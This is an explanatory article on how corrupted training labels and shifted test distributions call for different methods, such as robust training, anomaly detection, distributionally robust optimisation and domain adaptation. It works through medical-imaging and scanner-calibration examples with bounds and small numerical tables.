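# Corrupted training data and shifted test data: how the place of the anomalies decides the method

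## Four settings, by whether training and test data are clean

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm builds a predictive rule from examples labeled with the right answer. To build a model that reads chest X-rays, for example, developers collect several thousand images, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match most of the labels. A hospital then runs the model on new patients who have not yet been diagnosed. According to the teaching chapter *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), the simplest approach assumes the examples are accurate.

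Training and test data are often not clean. A clerk may attach one patient's diagnosis to another patient's scan, so that the model learns from a false example. Or the training examples may be correct, but a technician may later give the trained model a kind of image that was not among them. A remedy for one of these mistakes does little for the other, so the choice of method depends first on whether the training data, the test data, both or neither contain bad data. "Test data" here means any input the model receives in use, not only the inputs in a benchmark file.

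### Three distributions

Three probability distributions keep the cases apart. Each gives a probability to every possible pair of a scan, x, and a label, y.

- P*, the clean distribution, covers the scans and correct labels that the developers regard as the true ones.
- P_train, the training distribution, is where the training examples in fact come from. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, P_train includes those wrong labels and differs from P*.
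- P_test, the test distribution, is what the model meets in use, and the hospital judges the model by its errors there.

Clean data can still be uncertain. Perhaps six in ten patients with a certain faint shadow have pneumonia; that uncertainty is part of P*, and no amount of checking removes it. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) reserves the word "corruption" for the extra uncertainty that labelling adds. The same paper calls the clean distribution "notional". Nobody has the distribution itself, but it is the one on which the developers want the model's loss to be low.

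### The two-by-two table

*Robust training on approximated minimal-entropy set* (Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero, 2016) has a table that sorts supervised methods by whether anomalies appear in the training data, the test data, both or neither. They wanted a classifier that could tell the footsteps of a person alone from those of a person leading an animal, using acoustic sensors that sometimes fail in the field. An earlier version of the work, *Learning to classify with possible sensor failures* (2015), has the same table.

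| | Clean training data | Corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test data | Classical learning | Robust training |
| Anomalous test data | Anomaly detection | Domain adaptation |

In classical learning, P_train, P_test and P* are all the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of chest X-rays that expert radiologists relabelled for signs of pneumonia. A developer who splits such a set at random, trains on one part and tests on the other is in this setting, at least until the model is deployed elsewhere.

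Robust training is for the case where P_train differs from P* but P_test does not. The aim is a model that does well on clean cases even though some of its training examples were bad. PadChest, a larger collection in the same study, takes its disease labels from radiology reports. A misread report puts a wrong label in the training data but does not change the distribution of future patients. Another example, from Dietterich's *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, is a record that combines the test results of two patients.

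Dietterich also gives a good example of when to use anomaly detection, in which a classifier trained only on front views of the chest receives a side view. The training data are clean, but the side view is an anomaly in his sense, a point generated by a different process from the one that produced the normal ("nominal") points. Flagging the image is more useful than labeling it "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", because the model has no basis for reading it.

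In the last cell, both the training and test data contain anomalies, and the test population as a whole differs from the training one. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports a model that performed worse when it moved from Duke University to other sites. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. Flagging strange inputs one at a time would help little here, since nearly every input comes from a changed population. Domain adaptation instead refits or corrects the model for the new population, using labelled data from the old one and usually unlabelled data from the new.

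### The classical case in full

When all three distributions coincide, the standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developers choose a loss ℓ(θ, x, y), a number for how badly a model with parameters θ does on one example. Here it can be 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. They would like the smallest expected loss under P_test, but they cannot compute that, so ERM minimises the average over the n training examples instead:

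θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

A model's average error on old scans predicts its error on new ones if the old scans are independent draws from P_test and the model was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Suppose such a model has a true error rate of 10%. It gets each training scan wrong with probability 0.1, so its error rate over 10,000 scans is likely to be close to 10%. By the Chernoff bound, in the form that University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) gives, the average of n such outcomes misses its expected value by more than s, in a given direction, with probability at most exp(−2ns²). For n = 10,000 and s = 0.02, the bound is exp(−8), about one in 3,000.

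ERM, however, chooses its model after seeing the data, and the model that does best on that data tends to have been lucky. Suppose 1,000 worthless models each guess at random on ten scans. The chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%, and ERM would then choose such a model, with a measured error rate of zero.

The repair is to demand that no candidate be badly misjudged. With K candidate models, the probability that any of them has a true error more than s above its training error is at most K times the bound for one, or K·exp(−2ns²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for s gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

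true error ≤ training error + √( ln(K/δ) / 2n )

The margins for δ = 0.05 are as follows.

| Candidate models K | Training scans n | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.0 |

So if ERM picks one of 1,000 models and it errs on 4% of 10,000 training scans, its true error is at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence. This 2.2-point margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a thousand times as many would add just 0.7 points. Having a tenth as many scans would about triple it. A two-sided version of the argument gives a margin of 2.3 points for the same numbers, and it implies that the chosen model's true error is within 4.6 points of the best candidate's.

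This bound is useless for a modern neural network. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2^32,000,000 candidates, and with 10,000 scans the margin comes to about 33, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Tighter theories exist, but in practice developers usually hold back some labelled scans, finish training, and score the model once on those. For that score K is 1 and the margin is 1.2 points, however large the network. If a team tries 1,000 versions on the held-back scans and keeps the best, the margin goes back up to 2.2 points.

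This argument assumes that the scans are independent draws from the distribution on which the hospital will judge the model. If they come from somewhere else, the bound still holds, but for the error on P_train. A held-back set drawn from the same archive has the same problem. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out that performance on the development test set often fails to represent performance after deployment, because the data differ.

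Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate three ways a data-driven decision can go wrong: overfitting, contamination and distribution shift. Overfitting is a gap between the sample and the distribution it was drawn from, and the classical bound controls only this one. Contamination happens before the developers fit the model, and distribution shift happens afterwards. The timing also affects the mathematics, since methods for contamination optimise over a best case and methods for shift over a worst case.

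### How far apart two distributions are

When P_train and P_test differ, a useful analysis needs a measure of the difference. Two measures are in common use, and they can give very different results for the same pair of distributions.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

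In PadChest, 40% of the scans come from a machine labelled Phillips and 60% from one labelled Imaging. Suppose the model is used at a hospital that has only the Phillips machine. The probability that a scan came from a Phillips machine is 0.4 in PadChest and 1 at the hospital, so the distance is at least 0.6. For a finite list of outcomes, one can also add up the absolute differences in probability and halve the sum, which here gives (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania leave out the halving, so figures from different texts may differ by a factor of two.

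This distance suits the kind of damage in which someone replaces data. If a fault replaces a fraction η of a dataset, the total variation distance between the old set and the new one is at most η, whatever the replacements look like. It also has a direct link to error rates. "The model gets the diagnosis wrong" is itself an event, so its probability can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. If 5% of the training examples are corrupt, a model that errs on 6% of the corrupted distribution errs on at most 11% of the clean one. (That holds for a count of errors. A loss with no upper limit, such as squared error, has no such protection, and one wild value can dominate the average.)

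Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states a version, due to Ben-David and colleagues, that gives label disagreement a term of its own:

test error ≤ training-population error + average disagreement between the two labelling rules + TV between the inputs

With 5% error, 2% disagreement and a distance of 0.1, the ceiling is 17%. For the hospital with only Phillips machines, the ceiling is at least 65%, which is worse than a coin toss, though the model may still do well there. Vepakomma, in *Robustness in train and test time*, warns that such bounds can be close to vacuous for images. Photographs of dogs in a forest and of dogs on roads are very far apart by these measures because many pixels differ, but few of those pixels have anything to do with dogs.

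Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another when both are treated as heaps of earth. Work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Suppose we record only the average brightness of each of 100 scans, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In one case, a fault replaces a single scan of brightness 500 with a blank white frame of brightness 1,000. In another, a new scanner makes every image brighter by 2, and none of the new values equals an old one.

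| | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| One scan in 100 moves from 500 to 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 |
| All 100 scans move by 2 | 1 | 2 |

The second accident is a hundred times worse than the first in total variation, where it reaches the maximum possible value, but it is milder in Wasserstein distance. Total variation measures only how much of the data has changed. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the data moved, and therefore on the scale chosen to measure that movement.

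Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, call the replacement of a few points "global but sparse" and the slight displacement of many "dense but local", as when sensors are differently miscalibrated. The two need quite different methods, even for estimating an average. If every point may have moved, but by no more than ρ on average, the ordinary mean is off by at most about ρ. No method can do better in general, since all the points may have moved the same way. If instead one point may take any value, it can shift the ordinary mean by any amount, and the analyst needs an estimator that resists outliers. Such an estimator can do little about the new scanner, where no single image stands out.

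### Shifts that leave something fixed

A distance measures the size of a change but not its form, which is what matters for domain adaptation. Castro and colleagues call learning from the training set arguably pointless if nothing can be assumed about how the two populations differ, because performance in use can be arbitrarily poor. Robust training has a similar limit. According to a University of Washington lecture, nobody can tell the original data from a corrupted version unless the clean data has some structure. Every method outside the classical cell therefore relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

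In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a model's only input is the patient's age. At each of two hospitals, 20% of patients over 70 who come for a scan have pneumonia, compared with 5% of younger ones. If 30% of the patients scanned at the first hospital are over 70 and 60% at the second, the difference between the hospitals is covariate shift. The overall rate of pneumonia still rises from 9.5% to 14%, so a change in the rate of disease does not by itself point to the other kind of shift.

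Label shift is that other kind, also known as prevalence shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines it as a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed. The paper's motivation comes from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on a scan. Suppose a certain opacity shows on 80% of scans with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If half the patients have pneumonia, a patient whose scan shows the opacity has an 80% chance of having it. If only one in ten has pneumonia, Bayes' rule lowers that chance to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. The correct prediction for the same image therefore changes, which never happens under covariate shift.

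The terms "label shift" and "covariate shift" are used loosely. Roschewitz and colleagues formally define label shift with P(y|x) fixed, but the calculation above rules that out, and the fixed quantity should be P(x|y). *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes to call any change in P(x) covariate shift, even if P(y|x) also changes. Readers should check which quantity the authors hold constant, since the correction depends on it.

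Real cases tend to mix the types. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on 3-tesla research scans of mostly younger men and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines and older patients, so both image quality and anatomy change. The model may even learn that image quality predicts cancer, which would be an artefact of which patients were scanned on which machine.

### Where the table strains

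Whether data are corrupted depends on what they are used for. Roschewitz and colleagues assembled retinal images of high and low quality from several public collections, including pictures from phones. The phone pictures are substandard training data for a clinic with good cameras, but they are the most valuable examples for a screening programme that runs on phones, where the sharp images are the ones that don't belong. *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) goes further and treats any modification of a learning problem as corruption, whether it is good, bad or neutral in context. Xie and colleagues' list of anomalies includes mis-recorded measurements, which hardly anyone would want to keep, but also observations that occur "too rarely to be useful in training". A rare form of pneumonia fits that description, though patients who have it would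 presumably benefit from keeping it in the training data. By Dietterich's definition, it need not be an anomaly.

The label for the bottom right cell, domain adaptation, fits least well. Xie and colleagues describe the cell as the case where training and test sets are both corrupted, possibly at different rates, but domain adaptation doesn't require corruption. *Towards Corruption-Agnostic Robust Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes the usual formal setting as a labelled source population and an unlabelled target population with the same classes but different distributions. Two hospitals with clean records can fit that description. Corruption in both sets also doesn't always call for adaptation. If a faulty plate leaves a white stripe on 5% of scans, both in the archive and in daily use, P_train and P_test are equal and the ERM guarantee applies to the mixture of striped and unstriped scans.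 As a working test, a problem belongs in this cell if the two distributions differ in a structured way that a method can exploit.

Other problems in this fourth cell need other tools. *Anomaly and Novelty detection for robust semi-supervised learning* (2019) deals with training sets that contain wrong labels and outliers, and test sets that contain classes absent from training. One of its examples is food fraud, in which adulterated samples are mislabelled in the training data and new adulterants appear later. Standard domain adaptation assumes the same classes in training and test data, so it has no class for a new adulterant. In *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023), an adversary can corrupt a fraction of the training sample and also perturb the inputs at test time. Someone who knows that both the training and test data are unclean therefore still has most of the diagnosis to do.

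Wrong labels in an evaluation file fall outside the table. They are measurement errors, which change the score the developers compute but not P_test, the model, or its real error rate on patients. Xie and colleagues assume an uncorrupted test set so that the error they measure on it is an unbiased estimate of the error on the clean distribution.

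## Why the same outlying point is discarded in one setting and emphasised in another

Suppose a technician measures the brightness error of 100 scans. Ninety-five have an error of 0 and five have an error of 10. The hospital wants a single correction, θ, to subtract from the brightness of every future scan, and it scores the correction by squared loss, (θ − z)², where z is the scan's actual error.

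There are two possible explanations for the five high readings. The technician may have mistyped them, in which case future scans will all have an error of 0. Or the readings may be correct and come from a rare type of scanner, which is the only type at a new branch where the hospital will use the correction. In that case, future scans will all have an error of 10. The 100 numbers are the same either way, so no analysis of them alone can determine which explanation is right.

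Three estimates are natural here. Empirical risk minimisation gives the mean, 0.5. A trimmed estimate drops the 5% of readings that fit worst and gives 0. An estimate that limits the worst loss on any subgroup making up at least 5% of the data gives 5, as explained below. Their losses are as follows.

| Correction θ | Future scans all at 0 | Same 95-to-5 mix as the data | Future scans all at 10 |
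|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (trimmed) | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.5 (mean) | 0.25 | 4.75 | 90.25 |
| 5 (guarded) | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each estimate does better in one column. The guarded estimate does so much worse in the other that it beats the mean overall only if more than 27.5% of future scans have an error of 10.

### The two objectives

Blanchet and colleagues distinguish contamination, which happens before the model is chosen, from shift, which happens afterwards. Each reading of the five tens therefore has its own objective. Both objectives start from the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.

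For corrupted training data, the objective is

min over θ of [ min over Q in R(P̂) of E_Q ℓ(θ, z) ]

Here θ and ℓ are the parameters and the loss from ERM, z is one example, and E_Q is the average over examples drawn from the distribution Q. R(P̂) is the "rectification set", the set of distributions that the data might have followed before the corruption. The approach is called min-min because it searches for the clean dataset and the model that fit each other best.

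In the example, let R(P̂) contain every distribution that gives no reading more than 1/95 of the weight. This amounts to deleting up to five readings and spreading their weight over the rest. The loss is 0 when θ = 0 and the five tens are deleted, and it is higher for every other combination.

For a population that may change later, the objective is

min over θ of [ max over Q in B(P̂) of E_Q ℓ(θ, z) ]

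In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), developers pick the model with the lowest worst-case average loss over an uncertainty set, B(P̂). This set, also called the ambiguity set, contains the test distributions they want to be ready for.

To guard against high loss on any subgroup of at least 5%, let B(P̂) contain every distribution that gives no reading more than 1/5 of the weight, so that at least five readings must share it. If θ is below 5, the worst distribution puts all the weight on the five tens, and the loss is (10 − θ)². If θ is above 5, the worst distribution puts all the weight on zeros, and the loss is θ². The worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 5, where it is 25. The five tens have 5% of the weight in ordinary training, none in the best-case search, and up to all of it in the worst-case search.

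The result depends heavily on the choice of uncertainty set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. A set defined only by a mean and variance always includes some implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share both. Later work mostly uses a neighbourhood of P̂ with an adjustable radius. If the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, DRO becomes ordinary training.

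Some neighbourhoods, like the subgroup set above, only reweight the training examples. Such a set covers a hospital with an unusual mix of known scanners, but not one whose scans have an error of 20, since no training example has that value. A Wasserstein neighbourhood also lets the examples' values change, so it can include new ones.

### What the order of moves explains

Blanchet and colleagues present both cases as games against an opponent they call "nature", in which the player who moves second has the advantage. In DRO the statistician chooses θ first, and nature then picks the test distribution on which that θ performs worst. With corrupted data, nature moves first, and the statistician sees the corrupted dataset before choosing θ. Blanchet and colleagues conclude that the statistician can then be optimistic, because the corruption has already happened and the data still hold information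 about the clean distribution.

This motivates the min-min objective but doesn't prove that it works. In the scanner example, the order of moves alone would not change the answer. Suppose nature had to announce a distribution from the subgroup set before the hospital chose θ. If a share p of future scans had an error of 10, the best correction would be 10p, with a remaining loss of 100p(1 − p). Nature would pick p = 1/2, where that loss peaks at 25, and the hospital would again choose 5. The more important difference is what the hospital is trying to predict. Future scans resemble the other 95 readings if the five were typing errors, but they may not if the population changes.

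Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object more sharply that the min-min objective is "antithetical to a robust formulation", because a low loss under the most favourable distribution guarantees nothing about the loss under the true one. In their view, its supporters defend it indirectly, by showing that it reproduces estimators statisticians already trust.

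One such result, which Blanchet and colleagues credit to Jiang and Xie, recovers the median. The developers minimise the weighted sum of squared distances, Σᵢ ωᵢ(θ − zᵢ)², over both θ and the weights ωᵢ, subject to Σᵢ 1/ωᵢ = n². For a fixed θ, the best weight for each point is inversely proportional to its distance from θ. Substituting these weights turns the sum into the square of the average absolute distance. This is minimised by the median, which is 0 in the example.

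There is also a direct guarantee. Blanchet and colleagues adapt a theorem of Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt about estimating the mean of d-dimensional data when corruption has changed the distribution by at most η in total variation. If the clean data have light tails and a spread of at most σ, then with high probability the min-min estimate is off by at most a constant times

σ( η√ln(1/η) + √(d/n) )

No estimator can improve on this dependence on η, d and n. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The theorem requires that the rectification set contain only "resilient" distributions, meaning that removing a small part of the distribution barely changes its mean. Without a restriction like this, a best-case search could pick any subset of the data that happened to be easy to fit.

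Even a sensible best-case search throws away some good data. *Risk-averse optimization under distributional uncertainty with Rockafellian relaxation* (2026) tests a reweighting version of this optimistic approach, which it calls Rockafellian relaxation. The paper reports that the method reduced the error even when 40% of the data were corrupt, though by less than at lower levels of corruption. Lowering the parameter that governs removal eliminated more corrupt samples, but also more clean ones.

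Min-min problems are also harder to solve because they are typically non-convex, so an algorithm that improves θ step by step can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

A worst-case search on corrupted data has the opposite problem. If the clean distribution lies in the uncertainty set, the worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss in use, but that limit may be too high to be useful. In the example it is 25, and if the five readings were typing errors, the hospital would have a loss of 25 when it could have had 0. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) cites experiments in which unadjusted DRO became unstable and performed poorly when the data contained outliers.

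### Moving outliers back

A best-case search can move points instead of deleting them, as in *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper's rectification set contains every distribution that can be reached from P̂ by moving points at an average cost of at most δ, the budget, where moving a point a distance t costs t^r. The Wasserstein distances common in DRO use r of 1 or more, but this method uses an r between 0 and 1. This makes the cost concave, so each extra unit of distance adds less cost than the one before.

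The choice of r determines which points move, as the total cost of two plans shows.

| Cost of moving a distance t | One point moves 10 | Ten points move 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| √t (concave) | 3.2 | 10 |
| t | 10 | 10 |
| t² (convex) | 100 | 10 |

With a concave cost, moving one distant point all the way back has a lower total cost than moving ten points slightly. Blanchet and colleagues call these long moves "long hauls". With a convex cost, the total is lower when every point moves slightly.

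In the scanner example, a budget of 5 × √10 / 100, or about 0.16, is enough to move all five readings of 10 back to 0 under the square-root cost. With that budget, the best correction is 0 and the other 95 readings don't move. Under the t² cost, the best plan moves every reading, including the good ones, the same fraction of the way towards θ. The best θ is therefore still the mean, 0.5, unless the budget is large enough to gather all the readings at one point. In the paper's simulated regression, the convex cost likewise moved clean and corrupt points towards each other, and the fitted line tilted towards the outliers.

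The clearest theory is for absolute loss, |θ − z|. In that case each point either stays put or moves exactly to the current estimate, except possibly one for which the budget runs out partway. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sort the points by their loss under the current θ.
2. Spend the budget on the worst-fitting point, then the next worst, until it runs out.
3. Adjust θ using the points that remain in place.

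The set of suspected outliers can therefore change as the estimate improves, whereas removing outliers before fitting fixes the set in advance. With squared loss and a square-root cost, a point that moves at all goes at least two-thirds of the way to a perfect fit, but it gets all the way only if the budget is large enough.

Blanchet and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, with clean points centred at 0 and outliers at 25. With 45% outliers, the average distance from the estimate to the clean points was 2.25 for their method, 2.84 for the median, 3.05 for a trimmed mean given the true corruption rate, and 11.25 for the ordinary mean. With 20% outliers, the distances were 1.62 for their method and 1.68 for the median, a gap well within the error bars. The budget was the same throughout, and the method moved only about 10% of the points at every corruption level. It had an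 advantage despite leaving most of the outliers in place.

The main practical test used almost 2,000 sets of US stock option prices from 2019 to 2021 that a financial data firm had flagged as containing significant outliers. The task was to estimate the implied volatility surface, which describes how much the market expects a stock's price to vary, for each strike price and expiry date. The new method had an average percentage error of 22.5%, compared with 29.4% for a standard smoothing method and 23.6% for one that removed outliers before smoothing. The median errors of the new method and the remove-first method were almost equal, at 17.0% and 17.2%. Most of the gain came from the worst cases, with the 95th percentile of the error falling from 60.2% to 53.5%. These scores probably understate the benefit somewhat, since the held-out prices also contained outliers.

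Blanchet and colleagues also applied a version to neural networks that estimate volatility from German index options, after multiplying a fraction of the prices by ten. For the most accurate type of network, the average percentage error fell from 11.1% to 7.4%. Across all types, it fell from 6.1% to 6.0% when 20% of prices were corrupt, and from 11.5% to 9.7% when 40% were. This version is a heuristic and lacks the guarantees of the simpler algorithm.

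The developers still have to choose δ. If it is large enough to move every point to the estimate, the loss is zero whatever the estimate, so the data no longer help to choose one. The paper chooses δ by cross-validation, fitting with several values on part of the data and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. Cross-validation did not need clean data in the options experiments, but it might fail if the outliers formed a consistent pattern in both parts.

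Moving points suits problems with a numerical answer. In classification, Blanchet and colleagues expect it to be less effective and suggest reweighting instead. *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) describes a reweighting method for wrong labels. An example gets zero weight if its loss exceeds the smallest loss in the dataset by more than a threshold γ. If no example's loss does, the weights stay equal. In the scanner data at θ = 0.5, the losses are 0.25 and 90.25, so any threshold below 90 would remove the five tens.

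### A worst-case search that discards outliers

Best-case searches suppress outliers, whereas worst-case searches usually emphasise them. Chan and colleagues show that a worst-case search can also suppress outliers, and they attribute the usual contrast to a lack of assumptions about the clean distribution.

They start with data that are already corrupt and ask which clean distributions remain possible. A distribution P belongs to their confidence set if there is some Q for which

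KL(P̂, Q) ≤ r and TV(Q, P) ≤ η

Q is the corrupted distribution that produced the data. The total variation condition allows corruption to replace up to a fraction η of P. The other condition, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, allows for chance in the sampling. For a finite list of outcomes, this divergence is Σ P̂(z) ln(P̂(z)/Q(z)), which is large when a sample like P̂ would be very improbable under Q. The developers can then use this confidence set as the uncertainty set in DRO.

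Chan and colleagues prove that no smaller set will do. Suppose a method promises that its set will contain the true distribution, with a failure probability that falls faster than e^(−rn) as n grows, whatever the corruption does within its limit. If the method also responds continuously to changes in the data, its set must include every distribution in theirs. (For continuous measurements, their own set needs a slight enlargement before it meets the same promise.)

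If the developers assume nothing about the clean distribution, even this smallest set is very large, because it includes distributions that put 5% of their weight on any value. If a brightness error of 1,000 is conceivable, the worst-case loss at θ = 0 is at least 0.05 × 1,000², or 50,000. If the error has no limit, the worst-case loss is infinite for every θ. The developers also have no basis for rejecting the five tens, since a clean distribution might well produce them.

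An assumption about the shape of the clean data changes this. Suppose the developers know that clean errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but don't know its centre. Suppose also that they have a very large sample instead of 100 readings, in which 95% of the errors follow this distribution centred at 0 and 5% follow the same distribution centred at 10. If the developers allow for up to 10% corruption, the centre must lie between about −0.19 and 0.19. A centre of 5 or 10 would mean that nearly all the data were corrupt. The correction with the lowest worst-case loss over the remaining possibilities is 0, so the min-max objective now gives the same answer as trimming.

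The paper also connects the confidence set to an estimator that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Huber's estimator treats nearby points as the mean does but caps the influence of any point farther than a threshold k from the estimate. With k = 1, it gives 0.05 for the original 100 readings, compared with 0.5 for the mean. Chan and colleagues prove that, for estimating the centre of a known, symmetric distribution such as the normal, an interval around a suitably tuned Huber estimate has the smallest worst-case width of any fixed-width interval. Their confidence set is never wider and can be narrower. With 10% corruption and r = 0.05, both extend 0.66 either side of their centre in the worst case. With r = 0.4, the Huber interval extends 1.8, while the confidence set eventually extends at most 1.48.

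These results weaken the claim that timing dictates the objective. Developers with corrupted training data can use a worst-case search if they know enough about the clean data to rule out the outliers. The guarantee for the best-case search needed a similar assumption, resilience. But timing still matters for the new branch. Even if the hospital knows that errors on its usual scanners follow a normal curve centred at 0, that is no reason to expect the same of a different scanner, and the five tens may be its only evidence about that scanner's errors.

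The confidence-set approach is also hard to apply. With an assumption about shape, the set is generally intractable to compute and can split into separate pieces. In one example with 10% corruption, it consists of the centres from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2. The link to Huber applies only when a single number is unknown. Chan and colleagues leave open whether assumptions about shape are justified in practice, and for chest X-rays, nobody can write down a family of distributions that contains the clean one.

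Other methods make DRO itself robust to outliers. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) keeps the worst-case objective but allows for both replaced and displaced data. *DORO* (2021) sets aside the hardest training examples as probable outliers, then optimises for the worst case among the rest.

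## How to tell which setting applies

A training archive of scans is 90% type A and 10% type B, and every scan that a hospital now feeds its model is type A. The clean distribution may be all A, with a tenth of the training data polluted by a faulty import. Or the B records may be genuine, in which case the clean distribution is the 90–10 mixture and the hospital has stopped seeing such patients. As with the five high brightness readings, both explanations fit the data equally well. Here even the test data do not help, because both explanations give the same P_train and the same P_test. A statistical test can show that the two samples differ, but not which one departs from the clean distribution.

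If the hospital will see only A, both explanations favour a model that does well on A. They differ on whether the B examples are safe to learn from and on what happens if those patients come back. Deciding between them requires information from outside the two samples, such as where the B records came from or a radiologist's assessment of them.

Nobody seems to have a good default method, so it matters which setting applies. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on three kinds of shift, with label noise as a separate condition. The best method varied with the dataset and the shift.

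### Comparing errors on three sets

The diagnosis takes five steps, roughly in order of cost.

1. Trace where the training data and the recent inputs came from.
2. Hold out a random part of the training pool.
3. Obtain a trusted sample, a small set of examples that experts have checked and that represents the clean distribution.
4. Label a random sample of recent test inputs with the same care.
5. Compare the model's error rates on the three sets from steps 2 to 4.

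Tracing the records to their source can settle which setting applies, for instance if a log shows that all the B records arrived in one bulk import from a veterinary clinic. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wrote with American, British and New Zealand agencies recommends logging the path that data take and storing a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but the labels may already have been wrong by then.

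As a rule of thumb, the same guidance treats slow change in data during use as a sign of natural drift, and abrupt, dramatic change as a sign of an attack. This is weak evidence, because drift can also be abrupt. A new scanner changes every image overnight, and the guidance itself lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift.

It also helps to ask what people removed from the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a handwriting dataset whose makers throw out illegible characters, although people write some characters unclearly more often than others. Every remaining example may be correct, but the cleaning has caused a shift, because the model will be used on characters that were missing from its training data.

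The error comparison extends one in Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022). Ng's cat detector errs on 1% of its training images, 1.5% of unseen images from the same pool and 10% of users' phone pictures, which points to a mismatch between the pool and the phone pictures. With rates of 1%, 5% and 5%, the detector has overfitted instead. With 10%, 11% and 20%, it fits even its training images poorly, and there is also a mismatch.

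Ng's comparison depends on the pool's labels being correct. If they may be wrong, the developers also need the trusted sample. Assembling it requires outside knowledge, because someone must decide whether B patients belong in it. A sample of this month's patients would duplicate the recent inputs, so the developers could not use it to tell contamination from shift. A better source is the original records of the patients the training pool was meant to cover, relabelled by experts who do not see the archive's labels.

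The table shows the main patterns, with illustrative error rates in percent.

| Held-out pool | Trusted sample | Recent inputs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Classical setting |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | Corruption that the model has resisted |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | Corruption that the model has learned |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | Shift, or anomalous inputs in use |
| 14 | 5 | 14 | Resisted corruption, plus shift |
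| 5 | 14 | 5 | A flaw common to the pool and the recent set, such as the same faulty labelling |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | A hard task or a poorly fitted model |

Three pairs of these rows differ only in the middle column. The patterns are still only suggestive, because two problems can partly cancel each other out.

The 14s in the two corruption rows come from a pool with 10% wrong labels. If the errors are scattered at random and the model ignores them, its true error rate might be 5%. On the held-out pool it then disagrees with 5% of the correct labels and 95% of the wrong ones, or 14% overall. The errors might instead follow a rule. For example, a program that reads radiology reports might label a tenth of patients as having pneumonia when all of them are healthy and have a certain implant. A model that learns this rule can match 95% of both the correct and the wrong labels, which makes its true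 error rate 14%.

Even random errors can mislead a model if they mostly run one way. Let p be the true probability that a patient with a given scan has pneumonia. If the archive misses a fraction ρ₊ of real cases and wrongly records pneumonia in a fraction ρ₋ of healthy patients, then Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the probability that the archive's label is "pneumonia" as

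(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·p + ρ₋

When both rates are 10%, the expression crosses one half exactly where p does, so a model that learns the archive's probabilities well still picks the right diagnosis. When the archive labels 40% of pneumonia cases as negative and has no false positives, the expression is 0.6p, which reaches one half only at p = 0.83. The model then rules out pneumonia in patients whose real chance of having it is between 50% and 83%.

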